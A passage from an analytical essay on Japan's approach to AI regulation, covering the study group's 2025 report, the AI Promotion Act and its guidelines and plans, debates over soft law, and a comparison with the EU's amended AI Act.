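The panel recommended a law, though a limited one. In the Cabinet Office's final text of the interim report, it advised the government to respect companies' own efforts and to regulate by statute only where it could not expect voluntary action to work. It wanted legislation for three main purposes:

- to strengthen a central body for AI policy, which would write a national strategy and could ask ministries to cooperate
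- to have the government prepare guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process and find out how companies were managing their risks
- to let the government investigate serious incidents, advise those responsible and inform the public, with cooperation from companies in Japan and abroad

Existing regulators would continue to deal with medical devices, self-driving cars and essential services. The panel also asked the government to look into AI that screens job applicants unfairly. The panel named an applicable Japanese law for most of the risks in its table, but wrote "none" for the possibility that people lose control of an AI as capable as a human.

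The panel argued for restraint partly on the grounds that Japanese companies are so careful to obey the law that new rules might deter them from research and new services. The electronics industry association JEITA objected that the habits of Japanese firms were a poor basis for this argument, because foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan. Elsewhere in the report, the panel itself cited foreign companies' role as a reason to include them in the law, but it kept its argument about Japanese caution.

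The panel did not recommend penalties. At the fifth meeting, a member had argued that penalties at this stage would make everyone fixate on the exact wording of the duties, and that Japan could consider the next step once it had some experience. The panel argued that a law without penalties can still influence companies by stating their responsibilities. This argument is plausible for the cautious firms the panel described, but less so for the foreign firms that had lost interest in the guidelines.

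The public consultation ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025 and drew 4,557 comments. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, 1,868 individuals sent 4,217 of them, and 38 companies and organisations sent 340. Individuals often wanted penalties, disclosure of training data and protection against deepfakes. Some also wanted the panel or its hearings to include people whose work is used as training data. Organisations worried more about the burden of investigations and certification, and about rules that differed from those abroad.

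JDLA is not on the list of 38, although it had commented at length on the draft AI Business Guidelines a year earlier. It may have seen no need to comment because its chair and managing director were both on the panel. But the consumer advisers' association also had a member on the panel and still sent comments.

The panel then made modest changes. It added a recommendation on retraining and literacy, noted that some countries require labels on AI-made content, and extended its list of relevant laws. Officials said none of this altered the substance, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes of the final meeting, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). The addition on literacy matches what Okada has long recommended, but officials attributed it to the consultation.

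On 4 February 2025, at a half-hour joint meeting with the AI Strategy Council, Matsuo asked whether everyone approved the revised report. Okada was present, and nobody objected. He therefore went along with legislation as well as guidelines, including a legal basis for the government to investigate AI incidents. His assent does not show that he preferred this package to stricter or looser rules, or that he agreed with every argument in it. Another member, who did not object either, said at the same meeting that the state's duty to protect people's lives and rights could outweigh short-term innovation.

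## The AI Promotion Act and its first year and a half

On 28 February 2025, just over three weeks after the study group approved its report, the cabinet sent parliament a bill based on the report. Parliament passed the bill on 28 May, and the government promulgated it on 4 June. Most of the Act came into force that day. The provisions on a national AI plan and a strategy headquarters took effect on 1 September.

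According to Shinnosuke Fukuoka of Nishimura & Asahi in *AI新法を読み解く* (2025) ("Reading the new AI law"), the government said it was legislating because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and because the public was increasingly uneasy about it. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said the law would promote innovation and address risks, and that the aim was to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to research, develop and deploy AI.

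### What the 28 articles require

The Act defines AI by function: technology that stands in for human cognition, inference and judgement, and systems that use it to turn inputs into outputs. The definition names no technique such as deep learning, so it should not go out of date when techniques change. Most of the articles set tasks for the state. These matter most to companies, as One Asia Lawyers summarises them:

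- Under Article 7, any business that develops, supplies or uses AI should try to make active use of it, and must cooperate with the measures of national and local government.
- Under Article 13, the government prepares guidelines in keeping with international norms.
- Under Article 16, the government gathers information, analyses cases in which improper use of AI has infringed people's rights, and gives guidance and advice on the basis of what it finds.
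- Under Article 18, the government writes a basic plan for AI.
- Articles 19 to 28 set up the AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister leads and to which every cabinet minister belongs.

Half of Article 7 asks companies to use more AI, which is unusual for a law that is partly about AI's risks. The request is close to the message of Ryutaro Okada's 2024 talk in Ehime, that not using AI is the risk, although nothing connects him with the article's wording.

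Companies only have to try to use AI, but they must cooperate with the government. Article 16 is also firmly worded, since under it the government "shall" take the necessary measures, rather than "may". But a company that refuses to cooperate faces no penalty. The worst it can expect under the Act is more guidance and advice, and perhaps publicity, since press reports suggest that the government has considered naming companies in some cases.

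Parliament's committees attached resolutions to the bill asking officials to protect trade secrets and not to burden companies too heavily when investigating them. But the resolutions also asked the government to consider regulation, in proportion to the risk, if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. A supplementary provision of the Act requires the government to review how the law is working and change it if necessary. For this reason, One Asia Lawyers describes the Act as a possible first step toward stricter rules.

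### A service that makes sexual deepfakes

Suppose a company outside Japan runs a Japanese-language website where users can upload a photograph of a classmate and get back a fake nude image.

The Act probably covers this company. It has no express clause on foreign businesses, but the minister in charge told the lower house in April 2025 that it applies to those that target people in Japan, for instance by operating in Japanese. The images infringe the classmate's rights, so officials have good grounds to look into the case under Article 16. They can ask the company how the service works and what it does to prevent abuse, and the company has a duty to answer.

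Officials can then advise the company to reject photographs of real people or to label its images as AI-made. If the company ignores the advice, they can repeat it, and they might also publish the company's name. Publicity would worry a bank or a well-known AI developer, but it might bring more customers to a site whose whole business is fake nudes.

The Act gives the government no power to fine the company, close the site or compensate the classmate. The authorities would have to use general criminal law to punish anyone, and the most likely offences are defamation and distributing obscene material. The classmate would have to sue for damages. Prosecution and a civil suit would both probably work better against the user who posted the image than against the company that supplied the tool, and neither is easy to bring against a company with no office in Japan.

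Advice is much more likely to work on a large company whose general-purpose image generator some users abuse. Such a company has other business in Japan to protect, and it can add a filter without giving up its main product. Officials would also learn from the investigation how the abuse happens, and could tell other companies. The Act is therefore a reasonable way to deal with careless companies, but not malicious ones.

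### The guideline and the two plans

The headquarters adopted its guideline under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. It sets no absolute standard of proper conduct. Each organisation is to decide what is appropriate in light of what its AI does and its own role in society. The guideline repeats the ten principles familiar from the AI Business Guidelines and then asks companies and research institutions for five things:

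1. Manage AI over its whole life, with senior executives involved.
2. Explain, within reason, where training data came from, and tell users about the system's limits.
3. Identify how criminals might misuse the system, and work on watermarks or other ways to recognise its output.
4. Plan how to limit the damage and recover if the system fails.
5. Keep talking to the people and companies that hold the data, and, for the most influential AI, look for ways to share the profits with them.

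None of this is binding, but the third item gives officials something specific to ask the deepfake company about. The fifth goes further than JDLA's 2023 template, which covered copyright only as a legal risk to the company using the tool.

Four days later the cabinet approved the first basic plan, which promised "Japan's revival" through "trustworthy AI". The plan had four lines of policy: use AI more, build more of it in Japan, lead on AI governance, and adapt society to working with it. The cabinet intends to revise the plan every year for now and approved a second one on 14 July 2026. Its main theme is "AI transformation", which means redesigning how organisations work and make decisions on the assumption that they have AI agents.

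The second plan also contains three commitments on governance. The government will carry out its Article 16 investigations more quickly, set up a way for the headquarters to check whether rules and guidelines need changing, and keep actively reviewing the whole system, including the Act. The last commitment, made less than a year after the Act came fully into force, suggests that the government does not consider the matter settled, but it does not specify in which direction the rules will move.

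The signs so far are mixed. Early in 2026 the Cabinet Office asked the public which regulations obstruct the use of AI and which are not effective enough. The Japan Association of New Economy was one of those who replied, in its *Submitted Comments* (2026). In April the economy ministry explained how existing civil law deals with harm caused by AI, distinguishing AI that assists a person from AI that a person relies on as a substitute.

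In November a new government panel took up AI agents, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026) ("Who is responsible if an AI places an order over budget?"). It is considering who is responsible for a contract an agent makes, and how far AI may do work the law reserves for licensed professionals. The panel planned to set out its basic approach by the end of 2026. A clear rule on agents' contracts could increase companies' liability, while letting AI do licensed work would remove a restriction. The ministries also plan to cover agents more fully in the next AI Business Guidelines, due in March 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026) ("Updated AI Business Guidelines next March"). The proposed measures include giving agents as few permissions as possible and stopping them when something goes wrong.

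### Ryutaro Okada and JDLA since the report

Ryutaro Okada has made no known public statement on the bill, the Act or AI regulation since February 2025, and JDLA has no known position on the Act. The Cabinet Office's minutes list him as JDLA's managing director in September 2024, but it is unconfirmed whether he still holds the post in late 2026.

Work by other members of the study group has been easier to track. In March 2025, Susumu Hirano gave a talk on the bill and its response to risk, titled *AI法案とAI制度研究会* ("The AI bill and the AI Regime Study Group"). Keiji Tonomura co-wrote a guide to the Act for businesses.

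The closest Ryutaro Okada has come to judging government policy was in his Ehime talk of July 2024, before the Act, when he showed a slide from Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo. According to the slide, Japan had started from a difficult position but had kept playing the best moves for the past year, including the AI Business Guidelines, the Hiroshima AI Process, subsidies for computing power and work on Japanese language models. Okada presumably had no strong objection to the slide, but he may have shown it for reasons other than agreement, and it doesn't compare guidelines with binding rules.

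JDLA's main step in this period was its C certification, a voluntary check on companies' AI governance. The consultancy IGPI (2026) announced in August that it had obtained the certificate, and said it expected technology, law and public expectations to keep changing. Matsuo said in Nikkei Business that, after an accident, a company could use the certificate to show that it had known which AI it was using and had a system for managing it.

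This would help a company that has to answer questions under Article 16, although Matsuo did not mention the Act. It would be less useful to the officials asking the questions, because they need to know whether the system worked. The December guideline refers companies to the more demanding international standard ISO/IEC 42001. JDLA's certificate did not exist at the time.

### How soft the system really is

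Yoshinaga, a legal scholar at Keio University, gave the fullest defence of the Japanese approach in November 2025. Yoshinaga argues that Japanese companies tend to follow government guidelines even when the law does not require it, because they fear for their reputations, want to keep the government's support and expect stricter rules if they misbehave. Government panels also invite leading organisations to help write the rules, which implicitly commits those organisations to following them.

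JDLA is an example of this last point. Its chair led the study group and its managing director sat on it, so it would be awkward for JDLA to tell its members to ignore the result. But the same arrangement gives industry a say in how strict the rules are, and it does nothing about companies that weren't invited to take part.

Besides soft law, Yoshinaga points to binding laws that Japan has amended for particular sectors. High-speed algorithmic traders have to register and manage their risks, large online platforms have duties of transparency and fairness, and the Road Traffic Act allows highly automated driving only under certain conditions. Critics who say Japan has no AI regulation overlook these constraints. But Yoshinaga's examples also include changes to copyright and data protection law that made it easier to train AI models, so the number of amended laws is a poor measure of how well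 Japan protects people.

Tsugihiro Okada (another namesake) and Fumiya Igarashi, lawyers at Baker McKenzie, question the label "soft law" for another reason. Their best example is the agriculture ministry's guidelines on contracts for AI and farm data, which are formally voluntary. When farmers buy smart equipment with a government subsidy, the service contract has to comply with the guidelines. A supplier that ignores them breaks no law, but it loses every customer who needs the subsidy. The two lawyers suggest that this falls between soft and hard law, and some scholars call it "semi-hard law".

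The government can do the same when it buys AI. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued rules for buying generative AI that apply the common principles of the AI Business Guidelines to government contracts. This is probably the most effective way to give guidelines some force without new penalties, but it only reaches companies that want public money, so it does not reach deepfake sites.

The sharpest recent criticism is about copyright. Alongside the Act, the government drafted principles asking generative AI companies to disclose how they collect training data. A company either follows each principle or explains why it doesn't ("comply or explain"). In August, the Communist Party's newspaper attacked the draft in *生成ＡＩ規制骨抜き* (2026) ("Generative AI regulation gutted") for having no legal force or penalties, and accused the government of neglecting rights holders. The government adopted the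 principles soon afterwards, and Amber V (2026) reported in *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* that the Japanese public was sceptical for the same reason.

Yoshinaga's article predates this dispute but contains the obvious reply, that companies in Japan fear public disgrace more than fines and that a published explanation gives the public something to judge. This is a fair point about companies that publish honest explanations, but it does not help an artist whose work is in the training data of a company that publishes nothing, because the artist usually has no way to check. Public pressure depends on disclosure, so disclosure is the step that most needs to be a legal duty. Yoshinaga accepts that the soft-law approach rests on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger measures if these fail.

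In February 2023 the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe pointed out in *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応* ("AI regulation in the EU, the US and China, and what IT companies need to do") that the EU, the United States and Canada were all preparing AI legislation, and asked whether Japan meant to go its own way. This objection is now somewhat weaker, because the United States has since withdrawn its 2023 executive order on AI and still has no comprehensive federal law. However, California has had a binding law on the most advanced models since January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Japan has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but had not ratified it by August 2026.

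### What the EU's postponement shows

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU's AI Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to 2 December 2027. The retailer with a shop in Paris will not have to meet those duties for its hiring software until then. For AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, the duties now start on 2 August 2028.

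The reasons for the delay give some support to the idea that the EU is coming round to Japan's view. *AI 規正論 2.0*, an article on certifying AI systems written before the amendment passed, lists three: the technical standards that the duties depend on were late, the bodies that would assess systems were not ready, and EU leaders wanted simpler regulation. Japanese companies had warned of the first two problems when they told the study group that nobody had agreed how to test AI.

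But the EU has only postponed these duties. Companies still know what is coming and when, which is more than they can learn from the review clause in Japan's Act. The EU's delay is also not evidence that Japan's guidelines prevent harm. If the hiring software is biased, applicants in both Brussels and Osaka currently have to rely on older laws.

The EU also left other duties in place. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to meet its transparency rules for chatbots and AI-made content, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Japan's December guideline recommends that companies work on similar marks, but it sets no deadline or fine. The EU relaxed its requirement on AI literacy, JDLA's favourite remedy. Companies no longer have to ensure that their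 staff know enough about AI, but they must still take steps to support their learning.

The amendment made the EU AI Act stricter on sexual deepfakes. It bans AI systems that "undress" people in photographs or can produce child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries the highest fines in the Act. European regulators may find it as hard as Japanese ones to collect money from an anonymous site abroad, but they can act against a company they can reach without first showing which user harmed whom. Japan's Act gives officials no such power.
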